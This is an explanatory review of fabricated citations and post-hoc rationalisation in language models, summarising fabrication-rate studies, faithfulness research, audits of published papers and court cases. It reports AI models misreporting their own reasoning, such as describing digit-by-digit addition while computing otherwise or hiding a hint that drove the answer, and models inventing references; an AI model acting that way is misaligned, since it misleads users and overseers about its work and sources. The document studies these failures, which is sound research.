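# Fabricated citations and post-hoc rationalisation in language models, and why both persist as models grow

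## What counts as a fabricated citation and what counts as a post-hoc rationalisation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give sources and reasons with their answers. Some of the sources are what researchers call fabricated citations, which are references to works that do not exist. Some of the reasons are post-hoc rationalisations, which are justifications written for an answer the model had already settled by other means. A fabricated citation is a false statement about the world that anyone with a library catalogue can check, but a post-hoc rationalisation is a false account of the model's own workings, which nobody can check by looking things up.

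### How a model produces text, and what scaling means

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, attribute invented references to this process. They note that a model learns which words tend to occur together, whereas only a check against the outside world shows whether a reference is real. References are also unusually easy to imitate. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that they follow a rigid template, so a model can fill each slot with a plausible surname, year and journal whether or not the combination exists.

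Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because some documents do. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at four points in this process. The base model is followed by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Preference optimisation then makes the kinds of answer that raters preferred more likely. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

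Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model writes that it needs the third side, works out 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the sides to reach 30 cm. "Stated reasoning" covers both the chain of thought and any explanation the model gives afterwards, when a user asks why.

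"Scaling" has four meanings in the research on these failures, and a result for one may not hold for another. Developers can give the model more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They can train it on more data. They can do more reinforcement learning, as in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), where researchers gave a Claude model more and more training on hard maths and coding problems. Or they can let a finished model write for longer before it answers, which uses more computation per question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces results for a model called s1, which did substantially better on competition maths when it had more computation at answer time. Developers can increase one of these without increasing the others, so a newer model is not necessarily bigger. According to *The End of the Foundation Model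 Era* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training computation than GPT-4.5 and compensated with more post-training.

### Fabricated, erroneous and unsupported citations

Resnik and Hosseini illustrate the main distinctions with examples about Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. A reference to that book by "Tomas" Kuhn, dated 1963, is a citation error because the work is real but some details are wrong. A sentence that cites the book for the claim that ethical standards matter to scientific progress is an unsupported citation, because Kuhn made no such claim in it. A reference to Kuhn's *The Ethics of Science and Technology in the 20th Century* is a fabricated citation, because there is no such book.

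Current models often produce references with a real title, the correct first author and invented co-authors, and studies classify these differently. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, decided whether a paper existed by its title alone, so they scored such references as real papers with the wrong authors. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, counted a work as real only if both title and authors at least nearly matched. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or venue as only an error, but counts a real title attached to another real work's authors as fabricated, reasoning that the reference then identifies a work that does not exist. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, goes further and includes real titles with invented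 authors in the general category of "hallucinated" citations. One of Ansari's examples cites a real paper on testing chains of thought but omits two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it, and names the wrong conference.

A reader who searches for that title finds the right paper. On the definitions above, the reference is a citation error, because the work exists. Naboulsi's rule makes more sense for short or generic titles, where readers rely mostly on the authors' names to identify the paper. The difference between an error and a fabrication is also a matter of degree. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) documents "title drift", in which a generated title nearly paraphrases a real one, and author lists that recombine real surnames from the field. Once the title has drifted and the listed names don't match those on any real paper, the reference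 no longer identifies a particular work, so it is a fabrication. Each research team sets its own similarity threshold for deciding when that happens.

Journals and databases give papers unique codes, such as the digital object identifier (DOI), that lead straight to them. Topaz and colleagues found that a model gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular adipose tissue but the database number of an orthodontics paper. This is also a citation error, because the title still leads to the intended work. A reference with an invented title and invented authors is a fabrication, even if it includes a working code that belongs to another paper. The working link makes the reference look sound to anyone who clicks without reading. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented references led to real,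 unrelated articles.

A citation to a real paper passes every such check even if the paper does not support the claim. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, compare the citing sentence with the passage meant to support it, and call the citation incorrect if the passage does not. They sort the failures into nine categories. Some take little understanding to spot, such as a reversed finding or a changed number (the source reports side effects in 30% of participants, and the citing sentence gives 50%). Others need a closer reading, as when a result about Twitter is presented as a result about all social media, or when the source supports half of the sentence and doesn't address the rest. The researchers made most of their examples by deliberately distorting correct citations, so the mix of categories can't be used to estimate how often each occurs in practice. Their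 two annotators also disagreed fairly often about which category applied. Deciding whether a paper supports a sentence can require judgement, which checking that the paper exists usually doesn't.

Failing to find a cited work is weak evidence that it was fabricated. Academic indexes do not cover American case law, so when the legal database could not match a court decision, Naboulsi recorded it as "unverifiable" and did not count it as a fabrication at that stage. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* instead coded every article that the reviewers could not retrieve as fabricated. Such choices can greatly change the main reported figure. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, 89.8% of 500 responses contained a hallucination on a permissive count. The figure fell to 74.2% when citations that the checkers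 could not assess no longer counted against a response.

The word "hallucination" obscures most of these distinctions. Cohen and Yagel (2026), in *Did you cite your sources?*, use "hallucinated" for references that are fabricated, inaccurate or incomplete. A "fabrication rate" can also mean either a share of references or a share of whole responses. Naboulsi's main statistical test counts a response as fabricated if any citation in it is fabricated or cites a real work for something it does not support, although the study also reports the two separately. Responses that contain a refusal or "I don't know" instead of a source count as abstentions, not fabrications, so a model can have a low fabrication rate while being of little help.

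### Confabulation, lying and ordinary error

Suppose a student cites the nonexistent Kuhn book in an essay. If the student knows the book doesn't exist and wants the marker to believe it does, the citation is a lie. If the student read a book by another author and misremembers who wrote it, the citation is an ordinary error, because the student had some real basis for it and was trying to be accurate. The citation could also be what psychologists call confabulation, in which the student has no memory to draw on, but a plausible title comes to mind and feels like a memory. In that case the student has no basis for the citation but doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

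American rules on research misconduct make similar distinctions. As Resnik and Hosseini describe them, misconduct must be intentional, knowing or reckless (indifferent to a known risk), and honest error does not count. Resnik and Hosseini apply these terms only to the researcher who pastes a chatbot's references into a paper without checking them, but it is easy to start applying them to the chatbot too. *Scientific slop*, for instance, classes hallucination as "accidental fabrication" and fraud as intentional fabrication, a distinction that works well for separating careless human authors from those who cheated.

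For a model, the equivalent questions are about its internal state. Naboulsi states explicitly that deception requires a system to represent a difference between what it believes and what it reports, and to act on that difference. Outputs alone cannot establish this. Ansari writes of "deception strategies", but the evidence is the wording of 100 references in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and a reference that would fool a reviewer can arise without any strategy. "Confabulation" fits the default picture of a model that fills a gap with likely words, but it is still a hypothesis. Researchers can test it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activations. If probes showed that the activations reliably separated real references from invented ones even as the model printed both, recklessness would be the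 closer human analogy. "Fabricated" describes only the output, so writers can use it without accepting either view.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions for stated reasoning. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Either can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to produce similar ones. Its explanations will sound right, but they need not reflect what the rest of the system did. They worry most about explanations that are plausible and unfaithful, as when a judge reads a program's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend and believes it describes how the program reached that prediction.

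Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary program that marks the words in a question that supposedly drove its answer. It marks random nouns and verbs when its answer is right, and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, because they would learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation, but every explanation would be false. Readers' opinions of an explanation therefore cannot serve as a test of its faithfulness, because they measure its plausibility. Comparing an explanation with the correct reasoning does not test faithfulness either, since a faithful account of a wrong answer has to include whatever went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg further argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so every such explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

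The definition is still in use, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) shows, but nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Their conclusions can vary with the test, the task and the model. Barez and colleagues break the idea into four conditions for a chain of thought. Each step should matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the result. The conclusion should depend on the steps. The text should disclose every critical cause of the answer. The steps should be sound, meaning logically correct or otherwise up to the standards of the task.

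Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly, but they then treat the four conditions as jointly necessary. The first three are enough for faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Completeness also has to mean something less than a full record of the computation. An incomplete chain of thought may still have good monitorability, which is how well a reader can use it to predict a given fact about the model's behaviour.

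Post-hoc rationalisation is one kind of unfaithful reasoning, in which the model gives reasons for an answer that something other than those reasons has already settled. A chain of thought can be a post-hoc rationalisation even though it always comes before the answer on the page, if the answer would have been the same without it. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. If the student copies the answer and writes out a page of working that never mentions the note, the working is not the reason for the answer, even if it is flawless.

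### People who misreport their own reasons

The idea of post-hoc rationalisation is older than language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgements and give a plausible theory instead. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the one they thought was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

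In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were chosen to prompt a later answer. "Ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make "Tide" more likely when the students had to name a detergent. On average, the prompts doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs well but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

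Nisbett and Wilson support their claim that such answers come from general theories by comparing them with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect a rating. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were very accurate about the effects on ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but the readers' reports bore almost no relation to the real effects on ratings of how likeable, sympathetic or flexible the applicant seemed. So even a correct report may involve no self-observation. Nisbett and Wilson proposed crediting people with awareness of a cause only when their reports are more accurate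 than an outsider's guess, and the same test can be applied to models with little change.

The studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson raise themselves. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A prompt that made "Tide" a more likely answer may have mattered less than the reason the student gave. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision, while introspection is properly about the act of deciding. That objection has less force for language models, because identifying the causes of an answer is a large part of explaining it faithfully.

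The comparison with models is weak in other places. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects explained themselves after the event, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer. The model computes each later token from it, so the text can carry out some of the reasoning it describes. The closer parallel is the explanation a model gives when a user asks afterwards. The experimenters could also show only that position swayed shoppers as a group, whereas a researcher can ask the same model a question with and without a hint and compare the answers. The similar outcomes may also have different causes. A model trained on a vast amount of text in which people explain themselves could produce a conventional explanation by imitation, without any failed attempt at self-observation.

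### Correct answers and faithful reasons come apart

A good argument for an answer may not be a true account of how the model reached it, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing the two. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model used the reasoning it wrote. In the example of the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, the model could give a good or bad argument, and either could be a true or false account of how it got its answer.

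| | Faithful text | Unfaithful text |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer (30 cm)** | The text works out 13 for the third side, and the answer depends on that step. | The text gives 16 for the third side, then adds 13 without comment. |
| **Wrong answer** | The text adds the legs to get 17 for the third side and answers 34 cm. Changing 17 to 13 in the text changes the answer to 30 cm. | The question contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32 cm. The text goes through Pythagoras, answers 32 cm and never mentions the hint. |

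All four cases are illustrations, not recorded outputs. Barez and colleagues use the change from 16 to 13 to explain silent error correction, a pattern that earlier researchers documented in real models. Following the written steps would give 33 cm, so the 13 must have come from some computation that the text leaves out. The written reasoning is therefore unfaithful, but it isn't clearly a rationalisation, because there is no evidence that the model chose its answer in advance.

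Barez and colleagues also describe a correct answer whose explanation had no visible error. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, with an internal component for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method would have worked too, and researchers discovered the mismatch only by tracing the computation inside the model.

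## How often models invent references, and how the rate has changed

The best evidence on how often models invent references comes from Topaz and colleagues, who gave the same task to 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, removed one reference from each, and asked every model to supply it with its title, authors, journal, year and a database number. The models had no web search and had to rely on their training. The researchers searched four bibliographic databases for every title and checked the near matches by hand.

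In 50 of the passages, the reference the researchers removed was a fabricated one that they had previously found in print. Only 19 passages had contained a real reference. The researchers could therefore test whether models repeat fabricated references already in circulation, and the models rarely did. Their titles had an average similarity of just 0.34 to the printed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. These passages may also have made the test harder than everyday use, because there may be no real paper that supports the sentence.

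### Newer and larger models invent less

Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of the databases. Individual models ranged from 10.2% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) to 98.4% (Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral). Because the rates vary so widely, the overall figure mostly reflects which models the researchers included.

The five models first released in 2026 together fabricated references 35.3% of the time. One of them, Mistral Small, did so in 71.4% of its responses and accounts for about half of the group's fabrications. The combined rate for the other four is about 24%.

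Among OpenAI's main models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) fabricated references in 61.2% of responses and GPT-4o (May 2024) in 35.9%. The rate then changed little for a year and a half, with GPT-4.1 at 38.1% and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) at 36.4%. It fell to 14.5% with GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models also have more recent training data, so part of the improvement may come from training on more of the relevant papers. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, and later ones may do better.

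Size matters too. Wherever a developer supplied models of different sizes, the smallest one named the fewest real papers. The fabrication rates show a similar gap:

| Family | Smaller model | Fabricated | Larger model | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Flash | 76.7% | Pro | 50.6% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Scout | 81.4% | Maverick | 48.1% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 8 billion parameters | 91.7% | 235 billion parameters | 76.1% |
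| OpenAI, GPT-4o | mini | 83.4% | full model | 35.9% |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | 20 billion parameters | 89.2% | 120 billion parameters | 78.6% |

One would expect this pattern if larger models remember more papers. But models in a family can differ in training as well as size, and the study did not separate the two. Size is also a poor guide across developers. DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters anyone can download, fabricated references in 33.6% of responses, less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are also downloadable, fabricated them much more often than DeepSeek-R1.

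Models often got the authors wrong even when they cited a real paper. Topaz and colleagues checked the details of the 7,581 references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. Most of the wrong lists had the correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

Models that find real papers about equally often can differ widely in how accurately they name the authors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus 4.6 got the authors right for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet 4.5 for 28.7%. Opus 4.6 had the best overall record in the study, yet it produced a reference with every field correct only 54.6% of the time. Wrong authors count as citation errors, not fabrications, so the fabrication rate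 can fall while many references are still wrong.

### What the rate is a share of

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate in the study, but it declined 52.1% of the prompts, saying that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. The percentages imply that, of its 382 responses, about 199 were refusals and 39 named papers that do not exist:

- 39 out of all 382 responses is 10.2%.
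- 39 out of the 183 responses that offered a reference is 21.3%.

On the second count, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than the older Opus 4.6, which almost never declined and fabricated about 18.6% of the references it gave. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. But if Opus 4.8 had declined mainly when it would otherwise have invented a reference, the references it gave should have been noticeably more reliable than Opus 4.6's.

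The 10.2% figure is how often a request ends with a fake reference. For someone deciding whether to trust a reference the model has already given, the relevant figure is 21.3%. Because it declined so often, Opus 4.8 supplied a real paper with a working identifier in only 34.8% of responses, less than half as often as Opus 4.6. Only one other model in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of prompts, so for most models the choice between the two figures makes little difference. It will matter more if developers train more models to decline. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, uses yet another denominator, and counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

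The number of references per response also matters. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder ran the best-known early comparison, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short literature reviews on 42 topics of the kind first-year students get, such as the purpose of Stonehenge or the health effects of e-cigarettes. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, a drop of two-thirds. But GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works per review, so the average number of invented references per review fell by only about 40%, from about 2.9 to about 1.8.

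### How the task changes the rate

In Walters and Wilder's study, GPT-4 fabricated 8% of the books it cited and 70% of the book chapters. It cited only 23 chapters, but GPT-3.5 also fabricated 70% of the 10 it cited. A well-known book is mentioned many times in the training data, whereas few texts give the title and page range of a chapter inside it.

*GhostCite* tested 13 models by asking them for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science, which produced 331,809 references. About half were invalid, meaning that neither the databases nor a web search turned up a close match for the title. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed that 98% were invalid. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

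The field mattered almost as much as the model. Averaged over all 13 models, the fabrication rate was 28.8% for research on language processing and 80.2% for research on digital libraries. DeepSeek, the best performer, fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. The date of the supposed work mattered even more. Among references dated 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Training had ended before most papers from 2025 came out, and papers from just before a model's cutoff would have had little time to attract discussion. The real references that came up repeatedly were famous papers. These results suggest that a user who asks for recent work on a narrow subject, as researchers often do, will get a much higher proportion of invented references than the headline figure.

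Neither the length of the list nor a setting that combined web search with step-by-step reasoning made a consistent difference. However, the researchers switched that setting on through a third-party service that may not have activated each developer's own search tool.

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found a similar effect within a single medical specialty. GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental disorders, and 19.9% of its 176 references were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have much smaller literatures. For binge eating disorder, narrowing the request from a general overview to digital treatments raised the rate from 17% to 46%. These samples are small (the last figure is 11 of 24 references), but the differences are in the same direction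 as in the computer science results.

The wording of a request can matter even when the subject stays the same. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, produce a total of 36 academic-style documents. Stricter demands for citations coincided with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such demands, the more common problem was claims with no support at all. The sample is small, so the result is suggestive at best. It makes sense, though, because a model that must cite every claim has to supply some reference for a doubtful one, while a model without that requirement can make the same claim with no reference. A lower fabrication rate may therefore just mean that the unreliable material appears as uncited claims, which the rate does not include.

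### Why the studies do not form a trend line

Putting the reported results in date order can show almost any trend, depending on which ones are included. OpenAI's models seem to be getting rapidly worse if we use Walters and Wilder's 18% for GPT-4 in 2023, the 19.9% for GPT-4o in 2025, and *GhostCite*'s 50.9% for GPT-5. They seem to be improving if we start with the 55% for GPT-3.5 and end with *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026), which found that 7.1% of 2,736 references were fabricated.

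The studies disagree even when they test the same model:

| Model | Study | Task | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *Influence of Topic Familiarity* | Write reviews on three mental disorders | 19.9% of references |
| GPT-4o | Topaz and colleagues | Fill one gap in a biomedical passage | 35.9% of responses |
| GPT-5 | *GhostCite* | List 10 to 30 references in a field of computer science | 50.9% of references |
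| GPT-5, in the ChatGPT app | Bernstein and colleagues | Support a recommendation in orthopaedics, with web search available | 7.1% of references |

The reported rates differ most for GPT-4o mini. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier study of questions about hip fractures, in which 7.9% of the model's references were fabricated. Topaz and colleagues found a fabrication rate of 83.4%.

Several differences between the tasks help to explain this. A model writing a review can cite only famous works, whereas a model filling a gap has to find a paper for that particular sentence. Bernstein and colleagues asked about official treatment guidelines, which rest on a limited set of much-cited trials. They used the ordinary ChatGPT app, which could search the web without being asked, and they had no record of when it did. Their definition of a hallucination was unusually broad, and included real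 studies that PubMed, the main index of medical papers, didn't list. Bernstein and colleagues warn against reading their 7.1% as an improvement on the earlier 7.9%.

Walters and Wilder collected six earlier studies of ChatGPT, almost all of them on its first versions, in which the rates of invented references ranged from 17% to 94%. Because rates differ so much between studies of similar models, the evidence that models have improved has to come from comparisons within a single study. One from 2023 found a large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Topaz and colleagues found another from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5.

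Even when the rate per reference is low, the chance that a list contains an invented reference grows with its length. At 7.1%, a list of eight references has about a 45% chance of containing at least one, assuming each reference is independent.

### Fabricated references in published papers

While the best models improved, the number of invented references in the scientific literature went up. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit of published papers, also led by Topaz, that appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. The team scanned 2.5 million biomedical papers, published between January 2023 and February 2026, from the free archive PubMed Central. For each reference with a usable identifier, their software fetched the record it led to and compared that record with the details printed in the paper. If they differed in more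 than formatting, the software searched four databases for the printed title and classed the reference as fabricated if none of them had it.

Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 in 2,810 papers failed this test. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, a tenfold rise from 2023 in the share of affected papers. The "12-fold" rise in most news reports refers instead to the number of invented references, which went from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

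The software's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be real works. It probably missed far more fabrications than that. According to Practical Neurology, the team did not estimate recall (the share of all fabrications that the method catches) and left out references without PubMed identifiers. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so it could get into the sample only if a person or software had attached another paper's number to it. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, complained that the letter gave too little detail about how the AI system worked.

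Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, got a much higher figure. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review): arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They searched for every title in two large databases, used a language model to remove websites and other non-academic sources, and looked for the remainder in Google Scholar. Even genuine references can fail such a search because of typing errors, garbled text or obscure publications. The researchers therefore measured the failure rate before chatbots were in wide use, when it was stable, and treated any later excess as hallucinated citations, without trying to identify individual fakes.

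By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered the four archives in 2025. Their data stopped in August, so they assumed that the trend continued to the end of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample and evidently scaled up the result.

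Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their estimates for it differ by a factor of about 20. At about 39 references per paper, the *Lancet* figure for the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 0.013% of references, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%. Much of the gap presumably arises because the *Lancet* team excluded references without identifiers. But the excess method may overcount, because anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022 would also be counted as hallucination. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two estimates. Both audits show the rate rising, with the steepest growth beginning around mid-2024.

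Smaller studies that relied more on manual checking found the same trend. The *GhostCite* team audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing the suspicious references. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. The early figures show that untraceable references existed before chatbots did. One invalid title, a garbled version of a real one, appeared in 16 papers, and the researchers traced it to the "cite" button on a popular website.

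In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) counted only references with demonstrably false details at one computing education conference, and found 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Hand-checking matters because 229 of the 828 references that seemed to have the wrong authors were correct in the paper itself, and the mistake was in the digital library's copy of the data.

### Are language models the cause?

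The *Lancet* team could not tell how any given reference came about. They say the rise could also be due to changes in which journals the archive includes, or to paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. They found possible signs of mill activity. Two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

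In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern on arXiv, where the share of papers with a few unmatched references grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1. This looks more like ordinary authors accepting a few of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. If mills were the main cause, one might expect the inventions to be concentrated in a small number of terrible papers, such as one on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fake. The pattern doesn't rule mills out, since a mill could also produce papers with just one or two fakes. Mills can use chatbots too, so the two explanations overlap.

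There is more direct evidence that chatbots are a cause. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of abstracts, and found more hallucinated citations in fields that used AI more (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with stronger signs of AI use. This is only a correlation, and hurried authors might both use chatbots and be careless with references for other reasons. But carelessness existed long before the recent surge, so it is unlikely to explain the surge by itself.

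The rise seems to have come a little late to be explained by ChatGPT's release alone. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the *Lancet* team allow 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, which would put the first effects in 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the turning point was the arrival of AI search and research assistants that assemble citations automatically. The *GhostCite* team make a similar guess about the jump they found in 2025, but neither group tested the idea.

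### Invented cases in court

Fabricated citations also reach the courts. In October 2026, two High Court judges in England dismissed a challenge to the Crown Prosecution Service's decision to continue prosecuting a child. The senior prosecutor's written record of that decision had relied three times on a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference, because the legal principles she relied on were sound or uncontroversial.

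The judgment contains no explanation of where *R v J* came from. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the *Guardian* understood the case to have come from an AI answer shown in an internet search. The evidence is firmer for an earlier incident. Rose notes that in July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service admitted putting AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal.

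The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of confirmed and suspected UK cases of false citations generated by AI. It grew from 76 cases in early September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 on 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The list can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI, and judges and lawyers now have more reason to look for fakes.

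Courts have an advantage over journals in catching false citations, because opposing lawyers have a motive to look up every case. The child's lawyers discovered that *R v J* was missing from the law reports. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations. Nobody has a comparable reason to check the references in a paper on bowel surgery. When the *Lancet* team did their audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

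### How published fabrications can rise while models improve

The number of invented references that reach print depends on three things: how many references authors take from models, what share of those are fabrications, and what share of the fabrications nobody catches. Multiplying them gives the total. All the figures in this example are made up:

| | Year 1 | Year 3, same checking | Year 3, less checking |
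|---|---|---|---|
| References taken from models | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that are fabrications | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of fabrications that nobody catches | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| **Fabrications in print** | **2,000** | **7,500** | **15,000** |

The models in this example improve greatly, but use grows faster, so the number of fabrications in print nearly quadruples. If authors also become less careful, the number rises more than sevenfold. They might well become less careful, because someone who keeps finding no fakes may stop checking, unlike someone who finds four in a list of ten and checks every reference from then on.

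Nobody has measured all three quantities for the real literature, but there is some evidence on each. Use has certainly grown. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, although authors may use AI to polish a paragraph without asking it for references. The relevant fabrication rate is that of the models authors use, which may be older or smaller than the best available. Publication delays also mean that papers appearing today reflect the models of several months ago.

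Checking seems to be weak at every stage. In the *GhostCite* survey of 94 researchers, 17.3% of those who used AI said they cited papers it suggested without reading them. Of the 30 reviewers who answered, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated citations submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the published versions.

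Asking another model to check the references did not help much either, at least with 2025 models. *GhostCite* tested 13 of them on telling valid references from invalid ones, using 100 references, half of them valid. The average score was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The only model to score above 50% did so by rejecting nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

Ordinary database lookups are more promising, and 70.2% of surveyed researchers strongly supported building them into submission systems. If journals did this, published fabrications could fall sharply without any change in the models. That fall would be no better evidence about the models than the current rise is.

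## Why a model that knows more may still guess

In the comparison by Topaz and colleagues, even the best-performing models invented about a fifth of their references. One explanation, developed mainly by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, is that a model that has learned to predict text well will produce some plausible falsehoods, even if its training data contained none. On this account, developers could then train it to say "I don't know" instead, but the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

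### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich last Tuesday at a particular restaurant because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard makes a good prediction when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But a model that writes such sentences from scratch will describe lunches that never happened, because no general rule determines who ate what.

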